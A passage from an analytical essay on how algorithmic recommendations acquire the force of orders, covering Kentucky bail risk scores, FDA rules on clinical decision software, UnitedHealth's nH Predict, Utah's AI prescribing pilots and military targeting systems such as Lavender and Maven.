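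Albright, an economist, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. It excludes offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. The detailed numbers are in an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024). Among people at low or moderate risk, the share who got bail without money rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, relative to people at high risk, for whom there was no recommendation.

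The second comparison is at the cut-off, where people who scored 13 got the recommendation and people who scored 14 didn't. Before the reform, people just below the cut-off were already 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" rather than "high". After the reform, the gap was 13.7 percentage points. The 7.6-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

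That estimate is probably a little too high. Before the reform, judges and officers didn't have to discuss the risk level, so some of the change may come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, which lowers the effect to about 6.2 percentage points. This is still a large change, since only 16 per cent of people who scored 14 avoided money bail. In the 2025 version, the effect is 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the line.

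Stevenson's 4 points and Albright's 15 are compatible, because they measure different things. Many people who have to pay bail do pay it and go home. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but 11 of them would have found the money anyway, only four more leave jail. (The two studies also covered different cases and periods, so the real numbers needn't fit together this neatly.)

Most judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation told them little about the defendant. Albright thinks the recommendation changed who would get the blame. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Judges in New York have said similar things about that state's bail reforms. The effect also appeared among people charged with minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors. Their chance of avoiding money bail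 rose by about 15 percentage points, though a judge hardly needed a score to see that their risk was low.

This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them. It is weaker evidence that they followed it to avoid blame, because they may also have thought they ought to do as the legislature asked. Either motive would have led them to release more people. The two motives might lead to different decisions after someone on bail commits a notorious crime, when protection from blame matters most.

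By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). It also reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. The crew members had behaved similarly when they drifted back to their own stations after the inspector left.

Kentucky later went further and automatically released people arrested on low-level charges, with no bail and without a judge having to agree over the phone. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this program cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, a small enough increase to be chance. The program dealt with less serious cases than the 2011 law did, so the results aren't directly comparable.

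### The same score and a different bail

Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants than for white ones, and that differences in risk level didn't explain the gap. The Intercept reports that the gap was in moderate-risk cases. Stevenson told the magazine that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black.

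The 2024 version of Albright's later study points to a different main cause. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. Suppose one judge sees 100 white and 20 Black defendants, and another sees 20 white and 100 Black defendants. Before the reform, both let 30 per cent of defendants avoid money bail. After it, the first judge lets 50 per cent avoid it and the second lets 35 per cent. Overall, 47.5 per cent of white defendants and 37.5 per cent of Black defendants now avoid money bail, a new gap of 10 points, although neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

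Both explanations may be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Reading a judge's reasons might reveal that she applies "flight risk" more readily to Black defendants. Finding the second problem would require comparing judges with each other, because each judge's own reasons could be consistent.

### What the decider does and who must give reasons

The Court of Justice considered how banks use credit scores in practice, not whether an employee had to justify lending to someone with a low score. Kentucky's legislators required judges to give reasons for departing from a bail recommendation, but did not ensure that judges followed it. Lee and colleagues used a test like Kentucky's, classing a system as a manager if people had to justify departing from it.

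The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about Kentucky's score. A European court applying the SCHUFA reasoning to a score like Kentucky's would probably find that it wasn't the decision, since the median judge overruled the recommendation in most cases. On the reasons test, Kentucky's recommendation looks more like a command than SCHUFA's score does, because a judge had to give a reason for overruling it.

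But the judge gave those reasons to an officer who had no power to overrule her, and no one followed them up. Saying "flight risk" hardly accounts for a decision. If she had needed to write a paragraph for a senior judge to review, the same recommendation would have been close to an order. So the reasons test works only if it also covers who receives the reasons and what they can do about them. An employer or a court can check that on the day a system starts by reading the rules. The SCHUFA test needs months of records that only the bank holds, and even then the bank may have agreed with the score for its own reasons.

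The SCHUFA test is better at finding authority that nobody has written down. A bank employee doesn't need a rule telling him to follow a score if he can't check it and expects to be blamed for a bad loan to someone with a low score. Albright's results suggest how strong that expectation can be. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed bail decisions noticeably even though judges needed only two words to depart from it.

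A duty to give reasons can also protect the person the decision is about. Kentucky's rule limited the judge in favour of the defendant, who was in jail and not on the call. If the legislators had recommended detention and made judges justify release, the same duty would have worked against the defendant. A bank puts its applicants in that position if it makes employees explain approving a low scorer's loan but not refusing one, though it could require reasons for refusals too.

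## Health care: software defined as advice and a forecast staff were told to match

The European judges classified SCHUFA's score by how banks used it. American law classifies software for doctors and nurses mainly by what the developer intends it to do, so a developer can often tell before the first sale whether its product counts as advice. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, doesn't regulate it. But the FDA's test doesn't cover what an employer later asks of the people who use the software. Journalists have reported that managers at UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, gave staff a target of matching a forecast that the company calls a guide.

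### Four conditions for counting as advice

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions is excluded if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets the law in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The table paraphrases the criteria from that guidance and includes its examples of software that fails them.

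| To escape regulation, the software must | Software that fails |
| --- | --- |
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | A program that highlights abnormalities on a scan |
| Work with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or clinical guidelines | A heart-risk program that also uses genetic data of no established relevance |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | A program that works out insulin doses for diabetic patients |
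| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she needn't rely mainly on it | An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |

The rules on images and medical information cover the software's inputs and have little to do with authority. The radiologist whom Lee and colleagues interviewed was free to disagree with his software, but the software would still be a device because it analyses scans.

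The independent review requirement comes much closer to distinguishing advice from command. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the information it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for each patient.

Two of the FDA's examples show how this can decide whether a program is a device. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It isn't a device, because the doctor can see which facts about the patient it used, read the full study reports, and find out which studies best match the patient. Another program ranks approved treatments for depression in much the same way, and the decision isn't urgent, but it is a device because the doctor isn't given the full reports or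 told which studies best match the patient.

Both doctors may choose a different drug, but the doctor treating depression has no good way to tell when she should, like the bank employee who sees a credit score but not the factors behind it. The FDA expects developers to provide enough background information for a doctor to judge a recommendation, even if the software is proprietary. A developer that kept its main factors secret, as SCHUFA did, would probably not meet that expectation.

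### Alerts that leave no time to check

The FDA treats two almost identical heart programs differently because doctors can't review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid regulation. If it uses the same information to predict trouble in the next 24 hours, it counts as a medical device.

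Suppose an alarm warns a nurse that a patient is developing sepsis, and she would need 15 minutes with the chart to work out why it went off. If the alarm is usually right and delay is dangerous, she should start acting on it before she finishes checking. She is then relying mainly on the alarm, even if it is labeled decision support. The FDA also says that urgency makes automation bias worse.

Aviation regulators faced the same shortage of time with collision warnings, and required pilots to follow them. The FDA instead regulates a sepsis alarm as a device, so that somebody examines the software before a nurse has to depend on it. Classifying software as a device doesn't determine whether staff must follow its output. A nurse may still ignore the alarm unless the hospital has a rule against that.

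The 24-hour limit isn't a fixed rule either. At the FDA's online event for industry in March 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still pass, as could some alerts and some software for intensive care. The decision depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

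Whether a doctor has time to check a recommendation depends on her workload as well as on urgency, and the hospital sets the workload. A developer may reasonably expect users to have time for each recommendation, but a doctor who receives 60 in a shift may have no more chance to check them than the nurse responding to the alarm.

### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four criteria are in the statute and didn't change. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA's commissioner said the revision should "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the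 (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA reads the law as covering software that informs or influences a professional's judgement but doesn't "replace or direct" it. A list of options qualifies, even if it is ranked, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment counts as a directive. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For instance, a program can now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

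The FDA also changed how it treats urgency, which used to count against software under both the criterion about supporting recommendations and the one about independent review, but now counts only under the second. The agency's new leniency toward software that gives a single answer applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for that answer, so software that gives a single answer for an urgent decision remains regulated.

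The number of options was never a very good test of who decides. A developer could add two unsuitable antibiotics to the right one without giving the doctor any more real choice. But a doctor who sees only one antibiotic can check only whether it suits the patient, and may not find out that another would have been just as good and cheaper. Under the new policy, a program that omits a reasonable alternative shouldn't qualify for the leniency, but the developer is the first to judge whether there is one, and the doctor may have trouble noticing a mistake.

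The FDA says that software based on a large language model can also qualify as advice if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations well enough. The agency may ask for user tests when it doubts this, but it gives no specific guidance on what they should show. A developer could show that a careful doctor can check a recommendation in four minutes, but a hospital would also want to know how many of its doctors do so in practice.

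None of the four criteria covers what happens to a professional who disagrees with the software. The chemotherapy program would still count as advice under federal law if a hospital made doctors justify choosing any drug other than the top-ranked one.

### A forecast and a 1 per cent target

After a serious illness or an operation, older patients often spend weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. Many have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much nursing home or rehabilitation care a patient will need.

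The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff. The goal was to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

If the report is right, that is a very narrow margin. One per cent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours, so a single extra day would miss the target. Managers may have applied the target to averages, which would leave a little more room. An employee with 20 such patients would have 340 forecast days and a margin of 3.4 days. She could let one patient stay three days longer, but one extra day for a second patient would put her over the limit unless another patient left earlier than forecast.

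A target like this would also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose patients with a forecast of 17 days used to stay anywhere from 10 to 30, and after managers set the target, nearly all of them left on day 17. The forecast would seem very accurate, even though the patients differed as much as before. Anyone who later checked the forecast against these stays, or trained a new version on them, would be measuring how well staff had complied.

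Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, denies that the tool makes any decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said it is "used as a guide" to inform care providers and families about what help a patient may need. The spokesperson said that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

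This reply and STAT's report could both be accurate. An employee might make every coverage decision under the official criteria while her manager judged her by how closely the results matched the forecast. The forecast would then officially be a guide, but for her it would be almost like an order because she would have to answer for departing from it. If staff had no target for matching the forecast, or managers ignored the target, "guide" may be a fair description.

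The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs brought the lawsuit in Minnesota in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care that patients' insurance agreements covered, and that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with it, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*.

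UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the documents it had to hand over at first, and the court refused. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, wholly or partly, the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order lets the plaintiffs look for evidence, but it isn't a finding that their allegations are true. In May the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name their experts on whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). No court had yet decided whether the tool determined anyone's coverage.

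The documents could help settle that. If coverage ended on the forecast day far more often than on the day before or after, staff were probably following the forecast. The evidence would be stronger if this pattern appeared only after managers set a target, or if it was absent among similar patients in the same nursing homes who had other insurance. Staff appraisals would show whether anyone was penalized for missing the target. UnitedHealth could counter with cases in which staff extended care well past the forecast and nobody objected.

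### What Medicare and California require

The agency that runs Medicare addressed this kind of forecast in a memo to insurers in February 2024, three months after the lawsuit began. Insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they may not end the care because of the prediction alone. They first have to reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies for it. The memo explained a rule from April 2023, before the lawsuit.

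California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a doctor or another qualified, licensed professional to refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. If an insurer uses software in these decisions, the software must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. However, federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so the California law probably wouldn't cover patients like those in the Minnesota case.

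Medicare's requirement is easier to check than California's. If an insurer ends a patient's care on day 17, an inspector can ask for the reassessment from day 15 or 16, and the insurer has broken the rule if the file contains only the forecast. California's requirement that a professional decide is weaker on its own, because a doctor can sign a refusal without thinking much about it.

Neither rule deals directly with performance targets. A nurse who has to reassess each patient, but whose manager expects her to stay within 1 per cent of the forecast, has a reason to find patients ready to leave on time. The reassessment would at least put her judgement on record, where the patient's own doctor could dispute it.

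### Utah's prescriptions in stages

Utah regulators have set out in advance how an AI system can move from recommending treatment to prescribing it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency responsible for that rule also signs. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The system can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

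Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October, goes further because the AI writes a patient's first acne prescription. It may prescribe only certain creams and other skin treatments. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. Doctors give up control in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

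| Patients | What a doctor does | What happens to a wrong prescription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | The doctor can stop it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | The patient may already be using it |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | A doctor may never see it |

The state's own description, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Two independent doctors approve each prescription in the first stage, and the last stage involves checking at least 10 per cent of prescriptions every month. A company can apply to leave the first stage only if doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and it has missed no "hard stops", the rules that should block a prescription.

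On the ten-level scale of automation, the program moves from level 5, where it acts if a person approves, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs the person. By the last stage it is at level 8 or higher for most patients, and all of this can happen without any change to the software.

A bill that the same office drafted in November 2026 would turn these distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides, a "directive" system acts before a professional's review, and an "integrated autonomous" system works without meaningful review. A meaningful review must cover "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, so reviewing prescriptions afterwards or checking only a sample would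 not count.

Throughout the pilots, each prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence. When doctors check one prescription in ten, the other nine go out under that licence without a doctor having seen them. This is another case of the responsibility–authority double bind, although the doctor agreed to the arrangement and companies must have insurance or funds to cover harm from the AI. The draft bill would also hold the company responsible as a provider of care, which seems fairer because the company chooses the software.

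### What evidence should permit each step

Utah's medical licensing board thought the state was moving too fast, and in April 2026 it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Defenders of the plans can reply that continuous review may be worth little if a doctor approves hundreds of prescriptions for routine creams a day. Whether reviewing only a sample is good enough depends on what the earlier stages have established.

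Doctors who have checked only 100 prescriptions can't have learned much about rare mistakes. The table shows how common serious errors could still be after doctors have checked a given number of prescriptions and found none. If errors were any more common than the table shows, the doctors would have found at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

| Prescriptions checked without a serious error | Serious errors could still be as common as |
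| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 250 | 1.2 in 100 |
| 500 | 0.6 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 in 100 |

An error rate of 3 in 100 might be tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but not for a drug that could cause cardiac arrest. So the number of cases a company needs should depend on the most dangerous drug the AI could plausibly prescribe. Utah's pilots partly follow this principle by excluding controlled substances and, in Nolla's case, all oral medicines.

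The reviewed cases also have to be like the ones the AI will handle. Doctronic's agreement originally let the AI advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so it could have gained the power to renew a drug for which doctors had reviewed only two or three prescriptions. The state now requires 250 within each group of medicines.

Agreement with doctors is a weaker measure than it seems. Suppose 10 of 500 patients have a condition that rules out the cream, and the AI prescribes it to all 500. If doctors accept the other 490 prescriptions, they agree with the AI 98 per cent of the time, although it has missed all 10 patients it should have refused. The requirement of no missed hard stops is meant to prevent this, but it works only if such patients turn up. If they are 1 in 100, the first 100 patients have a 37 per cent chance of including none. Regulators should therefore also test the AI with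 invented patients who ought to be refused, including some who describe their condition badly. Utah says that outside auditors will stress-test the systems' safeguards.

Doctors who see the AI's choice first may also agree with it too easily. Suppose a doctor would have chosen differently for 12 of 100 patients, but approves eight of those 12 prescriptions because the AI's choice looks reasonable. The AI then passes the 95 per cent test with 96 approvals, though the doctor would have made the same choice only 88 times. For acne this may be harmless, because several creams can be suitable. But to measure how often the AI and the doctor would agree independently, some doctors would need to choose a treatment before they see the AI's.

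They should also do this in pairs for some patients, because doctors disagree with each other. If two doctors make the same choice only 90 per cent of the time, an AI that matches each of them 90 per cent of the time is doing about as well as a colleague. Utah expects companies to publish this comparison, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. In early results from the Doctronic pilot, which the state presented in slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the AI tended to be too cautious.

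After about three months, Doctronic was still in the stage where a person authorises every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. That order is sensible for safety, but it means the state may have to decide whether to give the AI more authority before knowing what patients gain.

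Moving from approval in advance to review afterwards also requires evidence about what happened to patients. A doctor who sees the same answers and photographs as the AI may miss the same things, as two reviewers at one screen could in Kraków. Only the patient can report that the rash got worse, and she may not know for several weeks. A minimum waiting time would stop the AI from reaching the next stage before anyone knew how the first 100 patients had fared, which could happen if they all signed up within a fortnight.

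Checking a sample of prescriptions finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, five of them seriously wrong, and doctors check a random 10 per cent, they have about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five. With 20 wrong prescriptions, the chance would be about 88 per cent. Before moving to a sample, regulators should know that patients and pharmacists can report problems and that someone acts on the reports. Doctors could check every patient who only just qualified for treatment, as well as the random sample.

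This evidence is about one version of the software. Andon Labs found that different models made different recommendations about the same late employee, and a new model might also assess the same skin differently. If a company replaces the model after the 500th patient, it makes sense to go back to an earlier stage, at least until the new version has matched the old one on stored cases.

Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason. After a severe adverse event, a company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors review everything. This gives the state more power to withdraw a system than most workers or patients have over the systems that affect them. But returning to full review requires enough doctors. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and each review took three minutes, having two doctors check each prescription would take 100 hours of doctors' time,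 while having one doctor check a tenth of them would take five. A company that had cut its medical staff to suit the smaller workload could return to full review only by making most of its patients wait.

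## Military staffs and targeting software

In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under a doctor's licence, even if software chose the treatment. Armies have used a similar arrangement for more than two centuries. A commander's staff officers gather information, make plans and draft orders, which go out under the commander's authority.

Archduke Charles of Austria wrote in regulations of 1805 that "the Commander-in-Chief decides what should happen and how". His chief of staff then worked out the details, so that each subordinate understood his task. But Charles had written a few years earlier that the chief of staff must also consider every possibility and not see himself as merely carrying out instructions. Armies needed chiefs of staff because planning had outgrown what one commander could do, and even Napoleon, who did his own planning, eventually found it too much.

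Armies have also tried to keep their planners from taking over command. In the United States, officers serve on the Joint Staff temporarily before moving to other posts, and the combatant commanders, not the staff, hold operational command. Planners who have carried out other people's plans, and expect to do so again, probably understand better what a plan requires of people. An army can't give a program this experience by putting it in charge of a battalion, but it could send the people who maintain the program to serve in one.

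### A staff officer at the Marne

In September 1914 Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, a German staff officer who commanded no troops, made an army retreat. The invasion of France had stalled near the river Marne. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, was far away in Luxembourg and badly informed, so he sent Hentsch to tour the armies by car, with oral instructions.

On 9 September, Hentsch reached the First Army, which believed it was winning. He told its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, that the neighbouring Second Army was falling back and that the First had to retreat too. Kuhl objected, but Hentsch said he had full powers from Moltke, and Kuhl gave way. The army's commander, Alexander von Kluck, was close by but never spoke to Hentsch. Kluck heard the news from Kuhl and accepted the retreat.

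Kluck formally commanded his army but had little real authority over this decision. Hentsch had just come from the Second Army, and nobody at the First could check his account in the time available. Two staff officers had settled the matter before it reached Kluck. If he had refused, he would have defied what looked like an order from supreme headquarters and risked leaving his army isolated. Historians have long argued about whether Hentsch exceeded his instructions, though an official inquiry cleared him in 1917.

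### Options the commander never sees

Decision-support software now does part of a military staff's work. It can combine images, video and intercepted signals into one picture, suggest possible targets, and rank courses of action, the alternative plans a staff prepares for its commander. A short training note from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can "quietly shrink command choice" by filtering options before leaders decide.

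Suppose a headquarters has 12 workable routes for getting supplies to a garrison that is cut off. A program ranks them by speed and shows the commander the top three, all by road. She rejects the first two and picks the third. She doesn't know about the seventh, a slower river route that would have kept the convoy away from a crowded refugee camp. Anyone counting overrides would think her very independent, even though the program had limited her choice to three routes.

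A human planner can also leave out the river, but a commander who knows her planner can ask what he left out and why, and he may remember that she worries about refugees. Software could give her some of this if it listed the routes it discarded, or showed which route would rank first if safety counted for more than speed.

Software may remove disagreements that would have warned a commander of an error. Staffs traditionally have separate sections for intelligence and operations. If both work from the same fused picture, they are less likely to contradict each other when that picture is wrong.

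### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that he said had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or examine the intelligence behind the choice. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

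The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the military also denies using an AI system to identify militants and calls Lavender "simply a database". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

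Lavender could have been advisory even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. An officer may have had full authority to reject a name but no basis for doing so. Calling Lavender a database doesn't settle how much authority it had in practice, since SCHUFA also supplied only information, and the European court looked at what banks did with it.

If the reported review times are right, a real check would have taken far longer. If a system marks 30,000 people, one officer spending 20 seconds on each would finish in about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about five working years. To finish the longer review in the same time, an army would need 60 times as many reviewers or a much shorter list.

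Checking that a target is male would also catch few mistakes. +972 reported an error rate of 10 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If ten of every 100 people are marked by mistake and nine of those ten are men, the check removes one person and leaves nine mistakes among the remaining 99.

On Abraham's account, the most important human decision came before any of these reviews, when a person or group in the army approved using the lists without a thorough check. That approval gave Lavender's output its authority. The officer who had 20 seconds per name authorised the bombing, but was applying a decision that others had already made.

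### Maven

The American counterpart began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone video. An early case shows how software can affect a decision without recommending one. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

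The commander was free to leave the vehicle alone, and nothing suggests that Maven proposed attacking it. But without Maven he might not have had a decision to make. Most of the other sensors were pointing elsewhere, so he probably had little to check the detection against.

The present Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software, combines data from many sources and speeds up target selection. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

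That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. These rates don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared some of the first day's list in advance. If 200 teams had shared 1,000 targets, each would have had nearly five hours per target. The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the number of strikes, but officials have been much readier to disclose the number of strikes.

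Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, one of those officials, added that such systems generate as many potential high-value targets as possible and do not assess whether striking more targets brings victory. A commander can reject individual nominations and still be fighting a war in which success means working through the system's list of targets.

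The worst known case is the strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, but *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the investigators' findings: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

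Petraeus may well be right, but his answer concerns formal authority. If the approving officer had the same old images as the software, she could have studied them for an hour and still approved the strike. She would have needed a newer picture, or a colleague whose job was to ask what the building was now used for. Erfan writes that the cuts had gutted the office for protecting civilians. Cutting such staff lowers the chance that anyone knows better than the system, so the system gains what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though its software and official role stay the same.

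Individual commanders also have less and less say over whether to use Maven. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Once neighbouring units plan and share information through Maven, a commander who stops using it may lose sight of what they are doing.

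### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on this subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that neither the 2012 original nor the 2023 version clarifies what "appropriate levels" means.

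There is a case for leaving the phrase open. A ship's crew shooting down an incoming missile and an officer choosing a building to bomb need very different amounts of time, so a fixed minimum would suit one of them badly. But nothing in the directive entitles a reviewer who gets 20 seconds to more time. The directive supports her somewhat better by requiring technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and clear procedures for switching functions off.

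How much of this applies depends on where the software is.

| What the software does | Do the directive's design rules apply? | Must senior officials approve it under the directive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated the weapon | Yes | Usually, before development and again before use |
| Proposes targets as part of a weapon, and an operator selects them | Yes | No |
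| Proposes targets at a headquarters, and people then order a strike with a separate weapon | Probably not | No |

The last row is the relevant one for a system like Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and it uses the definition of a weapon system in the department's dictionary, which includes related equipment as far as the weapon needs it to be self-sufficient. The narrower reading, in which targeting software is not such equipment, seems more natural because people can usually fire a missile at a target they found without Maven. A lawyer could still argue that the software counts.

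An officer choosing from a program's list is in much the same position whether the program is part of a weapon or runs on an office computer. She can decline the options, but she may lack time to check them, and she depends on what the program shows her. The directive's boundary makes sense for its stated purpose of preventing weapon failures that lead to unintended attacks, but it is a poor guide to who directs whom.

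Anyone who authorises or directs the use of a semi-autonomous weapon must still do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, whoever or whatever proposed the target. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, personnel also remain responsible for their use of AI. So the directive can apply to an officer who relies carelessly on Maven, even if it doesn't require Maven's designers to make careful reliance possible. The directive's definitions are in dispute, and Tan (2026) argues for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

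### Centaurs and minotaurs

Much military thinking about AI assumes that people will lead. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, called teams of people and machines "centaurs", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many teams to be "minotaurs" instead, after the creature with a bull's head and a man's body. In these teams, machines choose the goals and people do the physical work. Jadad's term for organisations in which AI drives the decisions comes from this military debate.

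Sparrow and Henschke argue that it is easier to replace the people who direct a unit than the people who carry things for it, because AI has advanced faster at planning and recognising things than robots have at moving through mud, clearing buildings or loading weapons. They compare this with Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and from where. If robots caught up, fewer people would take orders from machines, mainly because robots would be doing their jobs.

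Sparrow and Henschke argue that an AI's advice to soldiers will eventually have the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". Suppose a soldier's headset marks the left-hand road as safer, using data from drones that he can't see. He is inclined to believe it because it has usually been right. Sparrow and Henschke add that ignoring it may be wrong, since he would be putting his companions at risk by relying on his own, less informed view.

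Those three kinds of force can occur separately. The headset has psychological force if the soldier follows it without thinking, and normative force if he ought to follow it. It has institutional force, which makes it a command in the sense used here, only if he has to justify taking the other road. Regulators gave collision warnings that force, and many pilots still didn't comply. An army could likewise decide that a headset's advice remains only advisory. It would have to keep to that decision even after a soldier had ignored the headset and somebody had died, when his superiors would most want an explanation.

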